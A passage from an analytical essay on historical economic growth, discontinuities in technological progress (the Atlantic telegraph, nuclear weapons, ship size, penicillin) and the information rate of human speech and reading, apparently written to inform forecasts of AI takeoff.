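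Christiano also argued from arithmetic that growth must have sped up at some point. If the world economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have expanded 13,000-fold before 1 CE, which is implausible. He conceded that the argument is much weaker if growth after 1 CE was slower. If the economy only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, growth at that rate would mean roughly a hundredfold expansion over the earlier ten thousand years, which he found far more plausible.

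Roodman defended Kremer's statistics. Any curve can fit any history if its errors are allowed to follow any pattern. An S-shaped curve that went flat in 1950, for example, would be too low in every later year, and that run of errors in one direction would show it was the wrong curve. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel was too dismissive for writing that Kremer's regressions showed only that growth had increased. But Roodman also found it plausible that growth had risen in episodes, and he was not sure that people learn more from elaborate statistics on such poor data than from an ordinary argument.

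China has the best early records, and Christiano considered its population series the only one that could count as evidence by itself. He thought an accelerating curve with realistic noise would fit it well. But Garfinkel recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

### What radiocarbon dates add

Archaeologists can estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates instead of relying on the old guesses. They take every dated piece of charcoal, bone or seed from a region and count how many belong to each century, assuming that more people leave more remains. Two known biases make population growth look faster than it was. Older material has had longer to decay, and farmers in permanent villages leave more datable rubbish than foragers who move camp.

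Garfinkel found that many regional series contain a burst of rapid growth some time after 10,000 BCE, which the researchers usually attribute to the start of intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique. Christiano was less impressed, because the bursts came at different times and followed different events, and simulations of continuous, random growth also produce bursts. He also suspected that researchers sometimes date the start of intensive farming by when population began to rise. Garfinkel put the chance that radiocarbon dates are almost useless for choosing between the two theories at about one in three.

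This evidence is mixed. In 2013 Stephen Shennan and colleagues found that population rose after farming reached most of the European regions they examined, but later collapsed. In 2016 Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly estimated that forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year for thousands of years, roughly as fast as European farming populations of the same period. That is more than a hundred times the growth rate of Hanson's hunting mode. Foragers spreading through a recently settled continent may have been unusual, but the result makes it harder to believe that only farming allowed faster growth.

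Other methods suggest that growth jumped with farming. Newberry cites genetic work by Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain, who found that farming populations grew five times as fast as hunter-gatherers had in earlier expansions. Skeletons from early farming cemeteries also point to a sharp rise in births. Farming probably sped up growth in many places, but a factor of five is far smaller than the 250 in Hanson's model.

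### England's better records

England has records of wages, prices and rents going back to the thirteenth century, and parish registers from the sixteenth. Even so, historians have had to revise their estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts cut this to about 0.5%, and Knick Harley similarly reduced the estimate for industrial output growth.

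Part of the revision came from giving cotton less weight, because cotton output grew very fast but started as a small part of industry. If cotton grows by 8% a year and everything else by 1%, total growth is 2.4% when cotton makes up a fifth of industry, but only 1.35% when it makes up a twentieth. Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution also means that Britain was richer in 1750 than historians had thought, so more of the growth must have happened earlier.

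Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national averages hide changes that people at the time rightly found revolutionary. Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire changed completely while some southern counties lost industry. The occupational figures mostly left out women and children, who did much of the work in the new factories and workshops. Berg and Hudson also objected to dividing the economy into a modern sector that improved and a traditional one that didn't, because small metalworking shops and potteries adopted new methods too. Crafts and Harley restated their own case the same year. In 1997 Peter Temin used trade figures to support the view that improvement was widespread. Britain exported many manufactured goods besides cotton, which would be surprising if only a few industries had become more productive.

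The two sides were partly answering different questions. Crafts and Harley were probably right that national growth rose slowly, and their figures have held up well. But a change in the kind of work people do can be a break even if the national average hardly moves for a generation.

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues extended the output figures back to 1270. They found that English income per person grew by 0.20% a year until 1700, mostly in two episodes, around the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century. From 1700 to 1870, British income per person grew by 0.48% a year. By these figures, the growth rate more than doubled after 1700, but income per person had already been growing before then.

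Income can rise without any improvement in technology, however, because after a plague fewer people share the same land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two with a simple equation:

$$w = \varphi + a - \alpha l$$

Here *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of real wages, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. With a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages, and α measures how much lower. The Black Death killed so many people so quickly that it works almost like an experiment. Bouscasse and colleagues use the change in wages and population between 1340 and 1360 to estimate α at about 0.7 in the simplest version of their model. Any later change in wages that population does not explain is a change in productivity.

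By about 1630, England had returned to nearly the same population and real wages as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed in between. Afterwards wages and population rose together. In the full model, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The most likely decade for the first break is the one that began in 1600, but the simplest version of the model gives only a 59% chance that it came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680.

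This model's assumptions could also have shaped its findings. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed two sudden changes in the growth rate, fixing one at 1810 and estimating the date of the other from the data, so even a gradual acceleration would have appeared as two steps. But when they divided the period after 1600 more finely, growth was 3.2% a decade up to 1640, 4.2% from then to 1680, and 4.5% from then to 1810. These rates look more like a step followed by a plateau than a steady climb.

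The size of the second step depends on what counts as productivity. In the simplest version of the model, productivity grew 19% a decade after 1810, nearly four times the final estimate of 5%. Most of the difference comes from adding capital and from letting land become less important as coal replaced wood and fodder. These changes reclassify much of the Industrial Revolution's productivity growth as structural change, but they don't reduce the rise in output. Since learning to run an economy on coal was a change in technology, 5% a decade probably understates the break.

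Records of people's jobs support the earlier date. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi estimated in 2018 that the share of English workers in farming began a long decline around 1600. Research at the University of Cambridge found that the main shift from farming to manufacturing came between 1600 and 1700, not between 1750 and 1850. These studies do not rely on real wages, so their agreement with Bouscasse and colleagues is good evidence that something important changed in seventeenth-century England.

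The English records also give reason to doubt world population as a measure of technology. Bouscasse and colleagues found that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. World population can therefore remain for several generations far from the level that technology would support, so it can't date a break to within a century.

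### Was 1700 the start?

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) uses world output to date the start of the Industrial Revolution, as part of an argument that industrial growth resembles a cancer. Naudé looked for the level above which the output figures follow a power law, meaning that the share of figures larger than *x* falls as a fixed power of *x*. For each possible level, he fitted a power law to the figures above it and measured the biggest gap between the fit and the data (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The gap was smallest at $871 billion, the estimated world output in 1700.

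The date is less precise than the method suggests. Naudé's table has only five data points up to 1700, for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700, so the method could hardly have produced an answer such as 1660. The test also ignores the order of the figures. A more serious problem is that a smooth curve, which has no starting date, can pass it. If output followed a hyperbola with *b* = 0.6 and were recorded once a year, the figures would come close to a power law with an exponent of 1.6, which is what Naudé found.

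Naudé also assumes that industrialization required at least six difficult steps, such as better institutions and cheap energy. In his model, this means output before 1700 should have risen with the sixth power of time. The accepted figures gave a power of 0.6, which would imply about one step, so he calculated new output figures for the years 2 to 1699 that match the sixth power. Because he derived these figures from his assumption, they can't support it. His date of 1700 is reasonable, but the English job records he cites are much better evidence for it than his test.

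### Did output ever double much faster than before?

Christiano proposed a simpler test for judging how suddenly AI might transform the economy. He would call the change slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same four-to-one rule to the past, using a series mostly from DeLong.

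The Industrial Revolution fits the rule. In DeLong's series without the adjustment for new goods, the doubling that ended around 1640 took about 300 years, and the next three took about 150, 85 and 40. Each took roughly half as long as the last, as on a hyperbola with *b* = 1. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution lies almost perfectly on trend in a "very crude" graph of output against doubling time. The group had not investigated the question, however, and took no considered view. On a graph covering so many orders of magnitude, a surprise of the size that Roodman found for 1820 can easily be too small to see.

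The same data also give different forecasts depending on the period extrapolated. For example, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* projected infinite output some time between 1700 and 2000 from growth between about 1 and 500 CE, but around 2100 from growth between 500 and 1000.

AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions to the rule, both long before industrialization. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. The first exception depends on McEvedy and Jones's unsupported claim that population doubled in that millennium, from 7 to 14 million. In HYDE's estimates, population rose only from 28 to 45 million, and it had already doubled more than twice in the previous 4,000 years. If HYDE is closer to the truth, the exception disappears. The second exception is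 more believable because farming began in those years, but there is too little data from before 10,000 BCE to check it.

### What would settle the question

The rise in growth itself is beyond reasonable doubt. In DeLong's series, world output grew by 0.08% a year between 1 and 1500 CE and by 2.9% a year in the twentieth century. Even if he overestimated output in 1 CE by a factor of ten, a far larger error than anyone has proposed, growth up to 1500 would have been 0.23% a year, less than a tenth of the twentieth-century rate. The rise has also lasted for generations, unlike the earlier bursts that faded.

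How suddenly growth accelerated worldwide is much less clear. England's growth rose in at least two stages over two centuries, and no other large region has records good enough to repeat the analysis over so long a period. Historians have begun to build output series for China and India, but the early figures still involve a lot of guesswork. Cold Takes suggests that perfect data might show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct growth modes in others.

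We can learn even less about causes from the data. If their date is right, Bouscasse and colleagues can rule out the Glorious Revolution of 1688 as the start of English productivity growth. Printing, rising literacy, overseas trade, the Reformation and the decline of feudalism all remain possible causes, and a more precise date would not let us choose between them, because they overlapped for a century.

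Better population figures for 1000 BCE to 1500 CE would be the most useful new evidence. The world's population grew about 8.5-fold over that period, by McEvedy and Jones's figures. If it followed a hyperbola with *b* around 0.5, its growth rate should have roughly tripled, from about 0.05% to 0.15% a year. If farming was a single growth mode, the rate should have stayed about the same. Over a thousand years, an error of 10% in one population figure changes the measured growth rate by only 0.01 percentage points a year, while an error of 50% changes it by 0.04. So figures accurate to within 10 or 20% could be used to distinguish the two theories, if they covered enough regions to average out plagues and wars. For 1 CE, the highest published estimate is still more than twice the lowest.

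## Do particular abilities jump or improve steadily?

Historians often know the speed of a ship or the height of a tower to within a few per cent, far more precisely than they know early populations. Researchers at AI Impacts collected such records between 2015 and 2020, mainly to help judge how abruptly AI might improve.

### Turning a jump into years

The size of a discontinuity, in years of earlier progress, also has to allow for the time since the last record. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain is worth 100 years at the old rate, but 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general, if a record rises from $x_0$ to $x_1$ in *T* years, and the earlier trend was *r* units a year, the discontinuity is

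$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - T$$

For an exponential trend, the same formula works with the logarithm of the record. If the record in the example had been growing by a third of a per cent a year, which is also 2 units a year when the record is 600, the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

Under the method AI Impacts (2019) describes, a record that stalls for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero, because catching up to the expected level doesn't count.

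The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends as much on how slow that rate was as on how large the gain is. The Eiffel Tower was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument, but it was a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, because that record had barely moved since the pyramids. Measured against the tallest structures standing at the time, the jump was only 54 years.

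AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. Many of these trends were too patchy for a jump to mean much, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that met this test with a jump of more than a century.

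| Event | Measure | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
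| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

These ten events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The share would probably be lower among trends picked at random, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They started with about ninety suggestions, many from people who answered a public request for examples, and also searched online for graphs with abrupt rises.

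Eight of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1957, which fits the view that the great break came in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But showing that a jump departed from an established trend requires good earlier records, and these are rare before 1800. This is presumably why the list omits a balloon flight in 1784 that was more than a thousand years ahead of the altitude trend.

### The Atlantic telegraph

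Until August 1858, news crossed the Atlantic only by ship, and the fastest ships took over a week. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took about sixteen hours by the new cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time for a message of 140 characters, which would have taken about four hours at the same rate. This length is somewhat arbitrary, but it affects the comparison, because Grace estimates that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner than the cable.

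The cable failed after six weeks. In that time the British government also exchanged messages with its troops, as Widdicombe (2025) notes, and one telegram stopped two regiments from sailing for India when the army no longer needed them there. For the next eight years everyone went back to sending letters by ship. The figure of 1,335 years for the second cable compares it with the first, which had not worked since 1858, but for a merchant in 1866 the second cable brought the entire improvement from ship to telegraph.

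Few people could afford to use the transatlantic telegraph. At first the company charged £20 for up to twenty words, about six months' wages for an English farm labourer. Merchants still gained quickly. The economist Claudia Steinwender found that the gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool narrowed by about a third once traders could learn the other city's price within a day. But according to an 1866 comment reprinted in The Nation's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power*, two mails a day had already filled merchants' days, and the telegraph then took up their evenings too.

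Telegraph cables produced no such jump on another measure, the amount of information a line carries per second multiplied by its length. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in this measure between 1840 and 2015. The group has since found errors in the study but thinks the conclusion holds. This is not very surprising, because the first Atlantic cable was extremely long but also extremely slow.

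### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Over the previous thousand years, roughly, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. On these rounded figures, explosive power doubled every 500 years, and the bomb added about eleven doublings at once, or some 5,600 years of progress at that rate. The fuller data in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* give about 7,000 years, and other plausible trends give more than 3,000.

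Early atomic bombs did not clearly reduce the cost per unit of energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, while each extra atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that figure to $111,000. These numbers are rough, partly because the price of an extra bomb comes from the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who guessed "about $25 million" when an admiral asked him just before take-off. The TNT price also leaves out the rest of the bomb, so conventional weapons cost more than it suggests. The cost of nuclear weapons did eventually fall enormously, but it took decades. By 2013, planned American weapons cost only about $400 per ton of TNT they could replace.

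In AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace suggested a general reason for this. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones, so progress on those measures is smoother. Armies also cared about energy per weight, but less than they cared about cost.

Energy per weight also overstates the immediate military change. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Five months later a single bomber did comparable damage to Hiroshima. The atomic bomb increased what one aircraft could do far more than it increased what an air force could do. The larger change came once governments had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles and could destroy dozens of cities in an hour without first winning a war in the air.

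### Printing

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates for Western Europe by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden. Its summary dates the printing press to 1492, but Johannes Gutenberg had printed his Bible by about 1455. Book output was 180 years ahead of trend in 1500 and another 138 years ahead in 1550. But it had also been 161 years ahead in 900 and 134 years ahead in 1200, before Europe had printing presses. With only one figure per century, noise can easily put a point a hundred years off the trend.

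The change in the growth rate is much clearer. Output doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards. Over three centuries, output would grow about sevenfold at the old rate and about 126-fold at the new one. The first doubling time could be well off because the manuscript figures involve so many corrections, but only a very large error would close that gap.

Readers gained less than printers did. By one estimate, printing cut the labour needed for each copy by a factor of about 340, but book prices in the Netherlands fell only about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, probably because printers still had to buy paper and sell what they printed. The number of new books can still be a poor measure of how much readers benefit. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 as language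 models spread, but that books containing AI text raised the net benefit to readers by only 7% in 2025.

### Penicillin

American deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, and doctors usually credit penicillin. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest was five years, around 1940, but in June 1942 the country still had only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of the early fall.

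Before penicillin, doctors could already cure syphilis with arsenic and bismuth. More than 90% of patients who completed that treatment recovered, compared with about 85% of early penicillin patients. But the older treatment took a year of injections and could poison the patient, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. So out of a hundred patients who started treatment, the older drugs cured about 23 and penicillin about 85, even though the usual measure of a drug, the cure rate among patients who complete treatment, had not improved.

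Syphilis was probably a poor disease to choose, because a treatment already existed. Infection of the heart valves was almost always fatal before antibiotics, and *The future of antibiotics* estimates that the drugs saved 75 of every hundred patients. The same article quotes a doctor who remembered the change as sudden: "One day we could not save lives, or hardly any lives".

Italy's experience differed from that of the United States, where penicillin followed several years of other progress. Penicillin became widely available in Italy in 1947, free to anyone with a prescription. NBER's *Reductions in Mortality Rates and Health Disparities with the Introduction of Penicillin* reports that deaths from diseases the drug could treat, including pneumonia, scarlet fever and syphilis, then fell sharply, by an estimated 58%. Deaths from influenza, cancer and heart disease did not. This is good evidence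 that a drug can produce a sudden fall in deaths if it reaches everyone at once.

Some of that progress came from sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for several infections. According to *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, the drugs cut American deaths from scarlet fever by 52–65% between 1937 and 1943. But a sharp drop in deaths from one disease can have little effect on overall mortality. Over the same period, the drugs reduced deaths from all causes by just 2–3% and added about half a year to life expectancy.

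### Ship size and the choice of curve

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) tracks the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. Tonnage is an old estimate of a ship's capacity based on its length and width. It jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times if the trend is modeled as linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards, but never if it is modeled as a hyperbola.

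One divided by the cube of tonnage falls along a nearly straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869. This corresponds to *b* = 3 in the growth equation used earlier for population, so each doubling takes an eighth as long as the one before. The data fit this surprisingly well. Record tonnage took about 150 years to double, from 1701 to 1852, and then more than doubled again by 1867.

If the *Great Eastern* belongs on the same trend, it was 416 years ahead of the exponential and 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. The second figure is almost meaningless because the hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858, however large, could have been more than 11 years ahead of it.

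The earlier ships are a fairer test of the hyperbola, which was still decades from reaching infinity when they were built. The *Hibernia* of 1804 and the *Queen* of 1839 were 25 and 41 years ahead of the other trend, although AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in either. The hyperbola removes these jumps too, which is some evidence that they were part of an accelerating trend. But the researchers chose the curve after seeing the data and had no theory of why ships should follow it. The curve also failed as badly as von Foerster's population curve, since about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*.

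In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives a third estimate for the same ship, a jump of about 40 years. He counted forwards to 1899, when the first longer passenger ship appeared, rather than backwards along the earlier trend.

He also studied record times for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured as the percentage of time saved. The first trips by liner and train, around 1870, were 740 years ahead by the first measure and 1,986 years ahead by the second. Measuring hours saved can't work indefinitely, because the trend eventually predicts negative travel times.

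### Fifty technologies from a list

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid choosing cases because they looked abrupt. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, ranging from glass to roller coasters, and read enough about each to judge whether it had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big (24% of the list). He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated that around 8–10% of technologies have a clear, century-scale jump at some point.

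This list is a better sample, but the judgements are much looser. Sempere says he barely knew some of the fields, and one of his 12 big jumps, the transistor, is only a "maybe". He meant the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made dense computer chips possible. The first ones, made in 1959, were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and in William Nordhaus's figures the growth of computing power per dollar barely changes pace around that date.

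The two studies overlap on eight technologies. Sempere thought seven of them had probably made big jumps, while AI Impacts found clear ones in only three. The counts differ partly because Sempere judged whole fields. "Rockets" covers centuries of work on accuracy, engines and range, and a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere. But AI Impacts leaves out real jumps when the records are poor, and Sempere thought it had done so with printing.

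A more basic criticism of both is that most people never saw the small steps that historians, with enough archival work, can nearly always find behind a famous leap. British shipyards improved steamships over half a century, but most of the Japanese who watched from the shore as Matthew Perry's American squadron steamed into Edo Bay in 1853 saw the result of all that work at once. The same trend can look smooth to engineers and abrupt to everyone else. This is a fair point about experience, but it makes the answer depend on who is watching, so it can't replace a measured trend.

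### What the jumps have in common

Several of the ten jumps happened because a technology could not compete until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. Aeroplanes then improved faster than ships, but none could cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as a liner, so the Atlantic speed record reflected sixteen years of steady gains in aeroplane speed all at once.

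For missiles, physics forced the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be going fast enough at the start to reach the other side. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the slowest launch that covers a distance *R* is at 45 degrees, and the missile crosses at a horizontal speed of

$$v = \sqrt{gR/2}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' Atlantic record for 1945 flew at 288. So if a missile of this kind crossed the ocean at all in the 1950s, it had to beat the record enormously. Grace points out that anyone who was following the steady progress of rockets could have predicted this.

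New physics explains two other cases. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so explosive power jumped from TNT to the atomic bomb with little in between. In AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace adds that the United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as it realised it could, so the bomb was probably already worth building when physicists discovered it was possible. The 1987 superconductor belonged to a family of ceramics that superconduct at temperatures most physicists had thought impossible.

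The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun needed no such discovery. Their makers were willing to sacrifice almost everything else for one feature, which made that feature easy to improve. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. This fits a wider pattern in Grace's data, in which features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7.

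Jumps also tend to be followed by faster growth. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 jumped at the time of at least one such change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may account for some of the overlap, because a single point far above the trend also makes the growth around it look faster. But the superconductor record really did accelerate, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

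### When a leap changed what people could do

A record shows that somebody could do something once, and widespread use usually comes later. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a converted bomber to win a newspaper's prize. Airlines didn't carry paying passengers across on regular aeroplane flights until 1939, and ships carried more people than planes until the late 1950s. Flying across became common for ordinary travellers about forty years after the 1919 flight, following many small improvements in safety, comfort and price.

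Some leaps had almost no such effect. The 1987 superconductor works when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that older ones need. But it is a brittle ceramic, hard to make into wire, and most hospital scanners still use the older materials. The *Great Eastern* lost money carrying passengers. Its size became useful only when a cable company needed a ship that could carry a whole Atlantic cable. In 1866 the ship laid a lasting cable across the Atlantic.

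The cable had a quick effect because slow news had been holding traders back. They already had ships, credit and cotton to sell, so they could act on a price as soon as they knew it. A faster cable would have done much less for someone waiting for the cotton itself, which still took weeks to arrive.

The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Printing and penicillin are not among the ten clear jumps, yet they surely changed more lives than the Paris Gun or the world's longest bridge. Printing did so mainly through faster growth that compounded for centuries, and penicillin did so by making a cure easy enough for patients to finish.

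## Have human bandwidth and brainpower stayed constant?

The Atlantic telegraph brought New York cotton prices to Liverpool within a day, but the merchants there read no faster than before and had the same sort of brain. Writers who think nothing before AI could count as a singularity rely on the claim that human bandwidth and brainpower stayed constant. Nobody measured either in antiquity, so the evidence comes from modern tests of speech and reading, fossil skulls, a century of intelligence tests and, recently, DNA from ancient bones.

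### Counting the bits in speech

In information theory, the less predictable a signal is, the more information it carries. A signal with probability *p* carries

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. Trott, in *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate*, imagines two languages with four words each. If all four words are equally likely, each carries 2 bits. If one word turns up 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the common word carries only 0.23 bits and each rare one 4.3. The average in the second language is about 0.85 bits, so its speakers would have to talk more than twice as fast to send as much.

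Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They measured speech rate by dividing the number of syllables by the time taken, leaving out longer pauses. They measured the information in each syllable by using separate written texts to calculate how hard it is to predict from the one before it. A syllable carries 4.8 bits on average in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables tend to speak faster, and the information rate averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.

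Information rates are similar but still vary by about 13% around their average, compared with 17% for syllables per second, so faster speech makes up for only part of the difference between languages. *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* (2021) reports that denser languages communicate faster. Individuals differ more than languages do. The fastest speaker in the recordings by Coupé and colleagues produced 9.1 syllables a second and the slowest 4.3.

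The figure of 39 bits per second also depends on how much context the listener can use. Someone following the whole sentence is surprised by the next syllable less often than someone who knows only the last one. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits per second, based on words instead of sounds. Both figures describe ordinary speech, so rates are comparable only if the researchers counted in the same way. Both also measure how predictable the signals are, which Trott stresses is different from how much they mean.

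Sign languages suggest that the mouth doesn't set the limit on how fast people communicate. According to *Professional or Amateur*, signers produce about two signs a second and seem to convey information about as fast as speakers, since interpreters can keep up in both directions.

### From living languages to dead ones

Cook (2019), in *How fast were dead languages spoken*, suggests estimating how fast the Romans spoke by dividing 39 bits per second by the average information in a Latin syllable. If Latin carried 6 bits per syllable, the Romans would have spoken 6.5 syllables a second. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the information rate of speech has stayed the same, so it can't also be evidence for that.

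The similarity among living languages is better evidence. Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Vietnamese have no known common ancestor, and their speakers' ancestors lived apart for thousands of years. If the rate had doubled since Roman times, it would have to have doubled separately in all these populations and reached nearly the same level in each. An old limit they all inherited is a much simpler explanation. Coupé and colleagues also think the underlying capacity has probably been "present in our lineage for a long time".

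However, all 17 languages come from Europe and Asia, and everyone in the study could read. Schooling might have pushed their speech towards a common rate. Recordings of people who never learned to read, especially in Africa, Australia and New Guinea, would be a stronger test because some of these populations separated much earlier from those in the study. For now, the evidence makes a large change since antiquity unlikely but can't exclude one of 10 or 20%.

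### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information passes through a person, from perception to action. An expert typist hits ten keys a second. If 27 keys were equally likely, the typist's rate would be 48 bits per second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, which makes the rate about 10 bits per second.

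Slow fingers do not seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfold contests, players study a Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible positions, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorized a cube in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, without having to move much.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, and several come from champions. Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that an ordinary person types 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second. All of these rates are tiny compared with the billion or more bits per second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

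The main criticism of the estimate comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*). But Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the argument is "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Lam and Zénon (2021) add in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* that earlier claims of a constant human rate came from simple tasks in which people chose between a few options.

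This criticism matters for the history of technology. A Roman apprentice learned to throw pots by watching a master's hands and practising for years, and much of that skill was unconscious. Nobody knows how many bits per second pass between people in this way, and the measured rates apply best to what people can put into words.

A bit also conveys more when the speaker and listener share more knowledge. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi wrote out in words that a square and ten of its roots equal thirty-nine, which a schoolchild now writes as *x*² + 10*x* = 39. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which each new definition builds on earlier ones. The length of a definition with every term expanded grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, but what mathematicians write stays about the same length. Two specialists today can therefore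 exchange ideas in a minute that would have taken their predecessors hours to explain, although both must first spend years learning the terms.

### Word spaces and silent reading

Reading is only moderately faster than listening. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute silently and 183 aloud. Most people read silently at 175 to 300 words a minute. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180, but listeners can follow recordings at up to about 275 before they start to lose much more of the content. So reading seems to let people take in words faster than a speaker talks without making the mind itself much faster.

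Training cannot raise reading speed very far. According to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter*, the fastest reading with comprehension in a laboratory is no more than 800 words a minute, and that requires a machine to flash one word at a time so the eyes don't have to move.

Records of reading speed go back only to the 1890s. Brysbaert mentions one of the few comparisons across decades, which used the same test on American students in 1928 and 1978. The 1978 students read more slowly, at 130 words a minute compared with 154 in 1928. This probably reflects the much larger share of young people who went to college in 1978.

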